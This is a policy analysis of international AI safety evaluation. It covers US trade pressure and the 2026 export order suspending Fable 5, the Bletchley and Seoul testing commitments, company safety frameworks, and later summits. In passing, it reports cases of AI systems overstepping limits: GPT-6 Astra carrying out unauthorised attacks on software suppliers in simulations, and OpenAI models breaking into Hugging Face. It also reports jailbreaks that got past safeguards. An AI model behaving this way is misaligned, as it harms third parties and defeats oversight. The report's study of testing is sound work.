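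Starting small has some historical support, since FATF began that way. But the United States was a founder of FATF and hosted the 1944 conference that created ICAO, and access to American banks and airports is much of the reason other countries take those bodies' judgements seriously. None of the institutions proposed as models is a case of importing states using trade to force a rule on the country that dominates the industry.

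### American pressure on European digital rules

Since 2025, the United States has often used trade to press other countries to regulate American technology companies less. In February 2025, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs over foreign digital taxes, fines and rules that he considered unfair to American companies.

In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada because of its tax on large technology companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. It sends about three quarters of its exports to the United States, so it had a lot to lose.

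The EU resisted more. In August 2025 it agreed a framework under which the United States would cap tariffs on most European goods at 15%. The EU promised not to introduce certain fees for using telecoms networks, and both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The European Commission insisted that its digital laws were not part of the deal.

Four days later, Trump threatened to impose new tariffs on countries with digital taxes or rules that he thought discriminated against American companies, and to restrict their access to American chips. Trager and colleagues had proposed restricting chips for the opposite reason, withholding them from countries that regulated AI too little.

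The dispute grew in November and December. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. After the Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million, the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named the French AI developer Mistral among several possible targets. The State Department then barred five Europeans from entering the US, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online content.

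In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise tariffs. The ruling took away a very fast way for him to carry out tariff threats. He could still retaliate under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows tariffs as well as fees on services, but only after an investigation.

Most of these disputes concerned online content, competition and taxes, but they give some idea of what might happen to a country that blocked an American model. The EU made several concessions on AI. It withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, and in 2026 it postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. But it did not change the duties for developers of general-purpose models or the date for enforcing them. The Commission also fined Apple, Meta, Google and X under other laws despite the threats.

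It is hard to say how much of the retreat was due to American pressure. In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The rules the Commission later postponed affected many more European businesses than the rules it kept. American threats probably worked best where Europeans also wanted relief. Retaliation would be most likely if the Commission fined an American developer over a frontier model or banned the model, which it has not yet done.

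For a smaller country, the risk of retaliation could cost far more than testing. Suppose it exports A$20 billion of goods a year to the United States, and an evaluation rule creates a 5% chance of an extra 10% tariff. The tariff bill would be A$2 billion a year, so the expected bill is A$100 million a year. Ten full evaluations at A$4 million each would cost A$40 million. The 5% is invented, however, and a rule that never blocked a model might carry almost no such risk.

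### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the United States cut foreign users off from a frontier model for the first time. It did so to protect its own security, not to change another country's rules.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who defended computer systems. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5. The order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

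Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that the researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that less capable models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could do the same. According to Anthropic, the researchers had not reached the abilities that made Mythos 5 unusual.

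Commerce imposed the order through an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs an export licence. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation, as Lawfare explained. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce cited two legal grounds. One was a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other was a rule against exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

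Both grounds were open to challenge. Commerce applied the military-intelligence rule to all foreigners, although the rule concerns particular countries. It also treated using a hosted model as an export, but in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export unless the user received the underlying technology. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under the export rules, which suggests that some legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

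Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the government's best argument, which is that access to a model might eventually give away its technology. A foreign company can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. But people can also reconstruct source code from finished software, with difficulty, and the export rules do not treat giving that software to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay concluded that the order's legal basis was novel and uncertain.

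The legal technology company Legion, an American customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. Legion claimed that its Canadian teams' loss of access had significantly harmed its business, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of suing.

On 26 June, Commerce let a group of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to search for security weaknesses itself, tell the government about malicious use, and help write standards for later models. Anthropic also promised American officials earlier access to its most advanced models and staff to help test them.

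Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

### What importing states could have done

No foreign government could have kept Fable 5 available. The UK AI Security Institute had helped test the model's safeguards before launch, but that gave Britain no right to continued access. An evaluation rule would not have helped either, because a country can use one to keep a model out of its own market but not to make the host state allow access from abroad.

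The June order is poor evidence of how much harm a long shut-off would do, because its disruption was probably mild by comparison. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses can have depended on it, and they could switch to an older or rival model. If the United States cut off every American frontier model for a year, many hospitals, banks and software companies abroad would have a much harder time.

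Foreign users did benefit in one way. Anthropic applied the new filter worldwide, so users in Nairobi and Canberra also got the fix it negotiated in Washington. An importing state that tests a model hopes for the same worldwide response, but the American government got it with a single letter in under three weeks.

The order also cut off Americans because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners in time. That gave the company and its American customers a strong reason to want the order lifted. HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic then changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If the company can tell Americans from foreigners next time, the government could cut off foreigners alone and would face less pressure at home to restore access.

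Importing states have some leverage because they can buy elsewhere. HSF Kramer warned that the order raised doubts about whether foreign businesses should rely on American AI. If many customers acted on those doubts, American developers would lose revenue. But the alternatives include Chinese open-weight models, which are much harder to control if they turn out to be dangerous. China may also withhold its most sensitive models from foreign buyers.

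G7 governments discussed access to frontier models after the order. A group of importing states could ask the United States for advance notice, exemptions for hospitals and other critical users, and access to the evidence. In return, they could offer to accept American test results or share information about misuse. A country that cannot get these terms can still require its banks and hospitals to keep a second model ready and practise switching to it.

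## What the Bletchley and Seoul summits obtained for independent testing

Britain tried asking developers to cooperate before the American government won better safeguards for Fable 5 by cutting off access to it. In November 2023 Britain brought governments and AI companies to Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit, and in May 2024 it hosted a second with South Korea. Nobody accepted a binding rule at either summit, but governments and companies made promises about testing, and there is now a fairly good record of which promises they kept.

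### What Britain settled beforehand

The most valuable promise came months before the Bletchley summit, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met three AI chief executives. He asked why they had signed a statement comparing the dangers of AI to pandemics and nuclear war. According to TIME's *Ground zero for AI safety*, he invited them to the summit and persuaded all three to let his government examine their latest models before release. A new task force, modelled on Britain's COVID-19 vaccine unit, would do the testing.

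In June 2023 Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had agreed to share.

One of the organisers told the UK Parliament that they chose the summit's date because OpenAI and others would release a new generation of models in 2024. They also kept the meeting small. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported that the guests would be roughly a mix of ministers, chief executives, academics and people from civil society. Matt Clifford, who helped plan the summit, said the venue was small and the organisers wanted a focused discussion.

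### The declaration and the testing statement

On the first day, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). They accepted that many of AI's risks are "inherently international in nature" and that frontier developers have a particularly strong responsibility to make their systems safe, including by testing them. Governments would develop testing tools and public-sector expertise, but their policies could differ according to national circumstances. The signatories did not promise to make testing compulsory or to have anyone other than the developer do it.

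A smaller group went further on the second day. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the EU. The declaration's other signatories, including China, Brazil, India and Kenya, did not join. All seven American companies that the Gradient Institute had counted as frontier developers took part, as did xAI and France's Mistral AI.

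The governments in this group recognised "their increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluators test frontier models developed in their own countries, before and after release. They also planned to:

- invest in public testing, depending on their circumstances;
- share results, where they could do so safely, with other countries where the model would be available;
- work towards common methods and, "in due course", common standards.

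Developers accepted responsibility for testing their models and dealing with the weaknesses they found. No company promised to hand a particular model to a particular tester, and there was no deadline or penalty.

The statement gave host states the main role in arranging outside tests. For an importing state, the plan to share results was probably the most useful part, but progress on sharing has been modest. According to UK AISI, the British and Australian institutes agreed in May 2026 to work together on best practice and share research findings, which falls short of a promise to hand over full evaluation reports.

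Sunak presented the statement as the end of companies marking "their own homework", but the UK Government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as saying that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". The summit did not set up the working group on an international certifying body that the Gradient Institute had asked for days earlier.

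### Early disputes over access

Britain used the Bletchley summit to launch its AI Safety Institute, which made Sunak's task force permanent (UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). Its first job was to prepare for the models due in 2024. By 5 February 2024, it had reported starting to test advanced systems before release. In May, it confirmed that it had tested a frontier model before deployment and described "real engagement" from the leading companies.

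Politico had reported much less favourably in April. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary, it found that only Google DeepMind had given the institute access before release, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had launched Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without allowing time for British testing. Its co-founder Jack Clark called testing before deployment "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

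Clegg's complaint is a decent argument for countries to accept one another's test results, but it hardly justifies giving Britain nothing, since the American institute was only a few months old and had barely begun testing.

It is hard to establish who broke a promise. *Safety first?* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, lists Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as the companies that had committed to give access before release. It omits Meta, which had signed only the looser statement at Bletchley. Politico's account relied on unnamed sources, and a government tester can rarely discuss a model that its developer has not announced. Nobody had publicly defined the promised "early or priority access", so a dispute like this was always likely.

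The institute's access to models improved. By its first anniversary in November 2024, it had evaluated 16 models, although some were already on sale (Ilott and Leung, *Our First Year*). It had worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Late that year, it and its American counterpart also tested OpenAI's o1 before release. By December 2025, the institute had evaluated more than 30 models (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*).

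### What the testers found and what developers fixed

In April 2024 the institute tested several publicly available models and found that even basic tricks could get past their safeguards. Its later work with developers was more thorough.

From May 2025, UK AISI staff repeatedly attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse while OpenAI strengthened them. The work continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased safeguards, models with some protections removed and its internal rules on biology. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by retraining the filters or improving how it enforced its policies. By the end, the testers thought the safeguards were substantially stronger.

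Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar experience. British and American government testers examined several versions of the filters protecting Claude, some before release. One attack exposed such a basic weakness that Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of patching the one fault.

These are the best examples of what Britain obtained, and the companies' customers in other countries presumably benefited too. Britain got this without an evaluation rule or a threat to close its market. However, the accounts come mostly from the companies, which chose what to publish and would be less likely to report weaknesses they declined to fix.

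The institute's own findings are more mixed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests. AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, although Computer Weekly reported that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many dangerous requests, had risen from minutes to several hours across successive models. Government testing and the companies' own work probably both contributed to that improvement. OpenAI, for example, ran more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards.

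A weak safeguard is often easier to fix than a model's tendency to misbehave. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The institute could not require OpenAI to retrain the model.

The institute can test open-weight models without the developer's permission. In July 2026 it and its American counterpart tested China's Kimi K3 and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading American closed models. Its developer, Moonshot AI, had not joined the testing statement or signed the Seoul commitments. But if testers have to wait until such a model is published, they can only warn people about it.

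Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung, who ran the institute in 2024, wrote that its tests were not "government safety certificates" and that there was "no route to safe AI from one country acting alone".

### What the companies promised in Seoul

At Bletchley the companies had mostly agreed with general principles. In Seoul, 16 of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which set specific tasks and a deadline. The signatories included the big American developers, Mistral AI, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and China's Zhipu AI. Four more joined later.

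Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, due in France in February 2025. In it, the company had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain what it would do if a model reached them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text of these commitments.

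The commitments are much weaker on independent evaluation. Companies should consider results from outside evaluators and governments "as appropriate". They must explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to assess their models, their frameworks and whether they follow those frameworks. A company could therefore keep this promise by stating that no outsiders were involved. Companies also promise to use external red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, but they choose the testers and what the testers can see.

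At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU signed their own agreement, but China did not. According to Freshfields, a law firm, the signatories aimed to develop shared risk thresholds before the next meeting in France. Those thresholds would have given evaluation rules the common pass mark they still lack, and in the meantime each company set its own.

### Who published a framework

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog, checked the original 16 signatories just after the February 2025 deadline and found that ten had failed to fulfil every part of the promise in public. It gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B−, and six companies an F.

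METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives the position for all 20 signatories about a month after the deadline:

| What the company had published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (a draft) |
| Something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

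The two counts are compatible because The Midas Project also judged whether a framework covered everything the company had promised. Meta, for instance, had published a framework, but it did not cover all of the company's promises.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) pointed out that none of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) had published a framework. Zhipu later made GLM-5.3, one of the models used in the attacks on South Korean financial firms. DeepSeek and Alibaba had never signed.

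Most American signatories published something, and the deadline probably helped. Only three of the twelve companies had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and Meta published its own in the month it was due.

### How good the frameworks were

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the French nonprofit SaferAI, is the fullest assessment of companies' safety frameworks. It scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

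These scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard. They also scored only what each framework committed the company to do, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third, but the researchers published the reasons for every score so that others could check them.

The criticism of the companies' independent oversight is more informative than their total scores. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero even on internal audit, which is a check by a company's own staff. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, so an outsider cannot tell whether a company has broken its commitment.

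A company can also change its own thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds that the final August 2025 version left out. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. xAI may have had other reasons for the change, but nobody outside the company had to agree to it.

The Seoul signatories promised to explain in public how and why their approaches changed. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of the frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. Of the changes, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. Readers relying on a company's own account of a revision could not have clearly identified 64% of the material changes, or 30% on a more lenient count. Companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them.

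An AI system did the first round of Zhu's coding, and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Some of the weakened commitments may also have been bad ones, but readers cannot judge whether a change was sensible if they are unable to find it.

Outsiders know even less about whether companies follow their frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposed hiring independent reviewers to check, and noted that Anthropic and G42 had already committed to do so.

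### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The most public dispute over the Seoul commitments concerned Google, which has its AI headquarters in London. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short report 22 days later and, on 28 April, a 17-page document with details of the tests.

Google had given the British institute earlier Gemini models (Fortune, 2025), but at first would not say whether it had shared this one. It eventually told TIME that the institute received the model only after its release.

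In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI UK (2025) accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments. They wanted Google to publish evaluations on a fixed schedule for every release and name the outside testers. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models were rigorously checked, including by the institute. It had earlier described the March release as "experimental", although it had offered the model to all its free users within days.

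The letter was right that Google had not been open about outside testing. It is harder to show that Google broke the Seoul commitments by giving the institute the model late, because the commitments don't require a company to involve a government before release. They also set no deadline for reporting test results, so they didn't require a report on launch day.

Like Google, OpenAI did not always publish safety reports on time. It released a research tool in February 2025 and the tool's safety report 22 days later. It also decided not to publish a report for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that this was "not a frontier model" (Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The signatories had agreed on a definition of frontier AI, but each company decided for itself which of its models met that definition.

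The British government did little in public. That July, the technology minister Feryal Clark (2025) wrote in *Google*, an answer to a parliamentary question, that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", but it had no penalty for those that did not.

### Why summits get promises more easily than compliance

Sunak obtained the first access promises by asking for them in person while offering an invitation to a prestigious event. A prime minister can get a chief executive's attention more easily than an official usually can. A short guest list also helps, because a company that refuses to sign stands out among a few rivals. Before Bletchley ended, South Korea and France had agreed to host the next two summits, so participants knew people would soon ask what they had done.

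Publicity works best for promises that outsiders can check, such as publishing a framework by a certain date. Very few people can see whether a company gave testers enough time, or whether the version they tested was the version it sold.

For the promise to hold, public criticism for breaking it must also cost the company more than keeping it. Suppose, with invented figures, that giving testers three weeks with a finished model delays $60 million of revenue, while criticism for skipping the test costs $20 million in lost business. The company will then skip the test. If testers can work while the developer is still building the model, the delay may cost almost nothing, in which case even mild criticism is enough to make the company keep its promise.

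This may be one reason access improved after 2024. OpenAI described its biosecurity work with the institute as a continuing collaboration not tied to any one launch. The arrangement is good for finding and fixing faults, but it leaves the developer free to launch before the testers are satisfied. A summit cannot change that, because only national governments can fine a company or keep its model off the market, and they need a law to do so.

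### Did voluntary testing take the place of law?

The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in May 2024 that testing was meaningful only if a regulator could refuse to approve a model. It wanted Parliament to let the AI Safety Institute demand access to models and their training data, and block unsafe releases. It also warned that a company could show testers one version and sell another. In the summer of 2025, Joseph Miller, the head of PauseAI UK, told TIME that voluntary commitments were "just not working".

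The critics are right that voluntary testing is weaker than a legal duty, as Google's late delivery of Gemini shows. Their stronger claim, that voluntary testing stopped governments from legislating, is much harder to support. The EU joined both Bletchley texts and passed the AI Act the following year. South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024 and passed its AI Basic Act that December.

Britain offers stronger evidence for the critics. When Computer Weekly asked the technology department about compulsory commitments, given the missing access, it answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). Ministers could point to the institute when asked what they were doing. But the wish to stay close to Washington could also explain the delay to Britain's bill, and no one can say whether Parliament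 would have acted sooner without the institute.

Defenders of the voluntary approach reply that any evaluation law needs people who know how to evaluate models. The British government had almost none in early 2023. Three years later it had a staff that developers took seriously, and it had released free testing software that other governments use. The EU, by contrast, has strong legal powers but too few experts to use them. If Parliament passed an evaluation rule next year, Britain could probably enforce it sooner than most countries could.

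The institute's leaders, Ilott and Leung, wrote in 2024 that a statutory footing, which the government was then planning, was a critical step towards "the power and independence required" for their work. The institute still lacks that footing, so developers can withdraw their cooperation and ministers can change what it studies.

Ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Rachovitsa argued in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that it now focused only on security and had abandoned wider harms to society. That goes too far, since in 2026 the institute was still publishing research on chatbots that flatter their users and on whether AI systems admit to being AI. But the worry about its independence is reasonable, because no law prevents a future minister from ending that research.

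The summits may have influenced legislation more through developers' safety frameworks than through testing. The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 both now rely on such frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation.

SB 53, however, requires little more on outside evaluators than the Seoul signatories had already promised. If the companies had promised in Seoul to give independent testers every frontier model a month before launch, and most had done so, California's legislators would have had a much stronger practice to write into law.

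## What later summits did with safety evaluation

AI companies have not promised at any large international meeting since Seoul to give independent testers every frontier model before launch. Governments met in Paris in February 2025, in New Delhi a year later, and in Evian and Geneva in the summer of 2026. At each meeting they asked developers for less testing of dangerous abilities than they had in Seoul.

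### Paris, February 2025

France invited about 90 countries to its AI Action Summit. According to GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, the organisers put the safety work from Bletchley and Seoul into a "Trust" track. Other tracks covered subjects such as the future of work, innovation and culture.

About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the closing statement. They praised the two earlier summits and noted the companies' voluntary commitments, but did not ask developers for new tests. The governments at Seoul had hoped to have shared risk thresholds ready by this meeting, but the statement contains none. It also does not name the companies that had missed that month's deadline for publishing a safety framework.

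The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Stronger language on testing might have persuaded Britain, but probably not Vance. The refusals had little effect on testing, since the British and American institutes kept examining OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards that year.

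At the Paris summit, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society, concluded that nobody had clearly defined what a good system of AI assurance should do. Assurance means checking whether an AI system is as safe and reliable as its maker claims. The nonprofit worked on the question for a year and released its report in New Delhi, according to the group's *Building Momentum*.

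### New Delhi, February 2026

Delegates from more than 100 countries came to the AI Impact Summit, the first in the series held in a developing country. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American think tank IAPS, noted that the New Delhi Declaration did not mention frontier AI or its risks. Much of the declaration's language came from earlier UN resolutions.

AI developers separately agreed, in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, to share anonymised information about how people use their models and to improve evaluations in different languages and contexts. IAPS called this a retreat from the Seoul commitments, though it conceded that the Seoul commitments had limited practical effect.

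The promise on languages is still useful to an importing state, because a developer that tests in Telugu or Kiswahili can fix weak safeguards before a regulator in Hyderabad or Nairobi has to find them. The promised usage data could help regulators choose what to test. If many people in a country ask a chatbot for medical advice, for example, the country's regulator should probably check that advice. But neither promise requires an independent tester or is aimed at weapons or hacking.

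The summit's seven working groups also included one on safety, chaired by Brazil and Japan. According to Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, the group planned a shared collection of tools for evaluating models and reducing bias. These tools could help a small country start testing, if developers give its testers access to their models.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether companies are keeping these promises. After the summit, Partnership on AI said it would track commitments from the whole series. In May 2026, civil society groups and others met Swiss officials online to discuss the next summit and asked for a public register that gives each commitment an owner and a deadline (Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026)).

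### Why the agenda widened

Part of the explanation is that host countries want something in return for hosting. India's government announced more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges around the summit. Abhishek Singh, one of its lead organisers, told Transformer that one aim was to present India as a provider of AI services to the world. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) describes the event as an attempt to make India an alternative to the United States and China as a technology partner.

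Governments had also become keener on AI's economic benefits. Tech Policy Press's *The G7 summit missed an opportunity for progress on global AI governance* (2026) suggested that rapid progress in AI might explain why they were turning from shared safety frameworks to national plans for innovation. Singh also observed in February that the worst fears of the previous two years had not come true, which was fair at the time, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face five months later.

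Critics think the wider agenda diluted the work begun at Bletchley. Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded the dialogue group AI Safety Connect, told Transformer that a summit with seven themes would do better to push one or two. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* pointed out that the UN, the OECD and the G20 were already working on AI's wider social effects when Britain started the summit series. Bletchley added a meeting about the most advanced systems, which few other forums could replace.

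Defenders reply that most countries have no frontier developers and little reason to attend a meeting about models they cannot build. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a nonprofit, said that people working on AI safety had done a poor job of including developing countries. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, agreed that mainstream safety discussions had neglected those countries' expertise and circumstances. At the online workshop with Swiss officials, participants wanted attention to biometric surveillance, the taking of data without consent, and data centres' use of water and energy, issues that a test for bioweapons knowledge does not address.

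Brazil, India and Kenya all signed the Bletchley declaration, though not the statement on testing, so it is too strong to claim that such states would not have joined a safety summit. The broader agenda in New Delhi probably attracted some of the extra countries, but Britain had also kept the Bletchley guest list short on purpose.

The series has produced less on evaluation since it widened, as critics say, but it is less clear that the widening was the cause. The United States had a new government by the time of the Paris summit, and a small meeting devoted to safety might also have failed if Vance had led the American delegation.

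### Evian, June 2026

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, days after the US government cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea took part as partner countries. On the last day, the leaders had lunch with the heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

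The G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) contains the main passage on frontier AI. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss AI's opportunities and risks, and asked a group of cyber experts to share more information about recent models, but they did not ask anyone to test a model.

In a separate call to protect children online, the G7 leaders supported "impartial evaluations and common standards in assessments methodologies" for AI models, to measure their effect on minors' safety. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, quoted this phrase as if it applied to AI models in general, but the rest of the leaders' sentence limits it to minors. The leaders asked their ministers to review progress by the end of 2026, but set no such deadline for work on hacking or weapons.

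*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that the leaders' texts also did not mention the G7's Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, which officials had updated in May. Companies can use the framework to report voluntarily how they manage AI risks.

G7 governments have a good record of keeping their promises on AI, although promises to hold discussions are easy to keep. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) put average compliance with the previous summit's commitments on AI, quantum computing and digital policy at 91%.

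### The executives' offer of common standards

The companies made the most ambitious proposal about testing at Evian. Altman called for an international forum that "establishes globally accepted standards for testing" and provides impartial analysis of models' abilities and risks. Hassabis wanted a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies, while Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" (Axios' *New global order* (2026)). According to a source quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, Amodei also wanted cooperation on access to frontier models, and a chip trade that excluded China.

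After the lunch, OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters that countries and companies were coming together around such a forum. He hoped its standards would help secure continued access to frontier models (Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026)). This appealed to governments that had just seen Washington switch off a model. In effect, they were offered a better chance of keeping their access if they agreed on tests with the Americans.

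A common test would also benefit companies. Kirton had written the day before that technology firms did not want to meet eight different sets of national regulations. Small countries could reuse the test results.

In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US telecoms regulator, argued that governments should accept the offer on two conditions: governments and civil society must help write the standards, and companies must be required to follow them. Otherwise, he warned, governments would appear to be acting while the companies solved only their own problem of conflicting rules.

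Wheeler's examples were the Financial Action Task Force and the Basel Committee, which sets standards for how much capital banks must hold. Central bankers founded the committee in 1974, although Wheeler wrote that G7 leaders created it after the 2008 crisis. He was still right about his main point, that the committee's capital standards have force because national regulators apply them to banks.

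Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the proposed AI forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. The board coordinates financial regulators and relies on its members to carry out what they agree on. A similar forum for AI could write a good test, but its members would still need their own laws to enforce it.

The standards Wheeler had in mind also differed from Altman's. They mostly concerned competition, such as whether app developers can connect to a company's models and get enough computing power. A forum could enforce these standards without testing whether a model could help someone make bioweapons.

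Importing states would be making a mistake if they refused a common test until the United States agreed to make it binding. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order rules out compulsory licensing and does not directly mention testing. If the other members insisted on enforcement from the start, there might be no forum. Canada or France could instead join, help to write the test, and make passing it a condition of sale in its own law. The bigger danger is a weak standard, because a body led by the host state and advised by its companies may set a threshold that every current model passes. Members therefore need to keep the right to set a stricter one.

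The leaders' growth statement does not mention the forum. It also does not take up a proposal, made in an article in the summit volume *G7 France*, that the leaders accept one another's assessments of high-risk AI agents before deployment. This would have been a form of mutual recognition, although the article said there were no agreed international standards for such assessments. Governments gave more immediate attention to access. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported that they discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to let other countries use advanced American models.

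### The UN Global Dialogue, July 2026

Three weeks after Evian, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. It was open to all 193 member states, as well as companies, researchers and civil society. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counted delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gave higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 people.

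The Dialogue's written outcome was a non-binding summary by its two chairs. CADE listed the recurring themes as closing gaps in access to AI, building capacity, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating internationally. One session covered safe and trustworthy AI, but the Dialogue did not require any developer to submit a model for testing.

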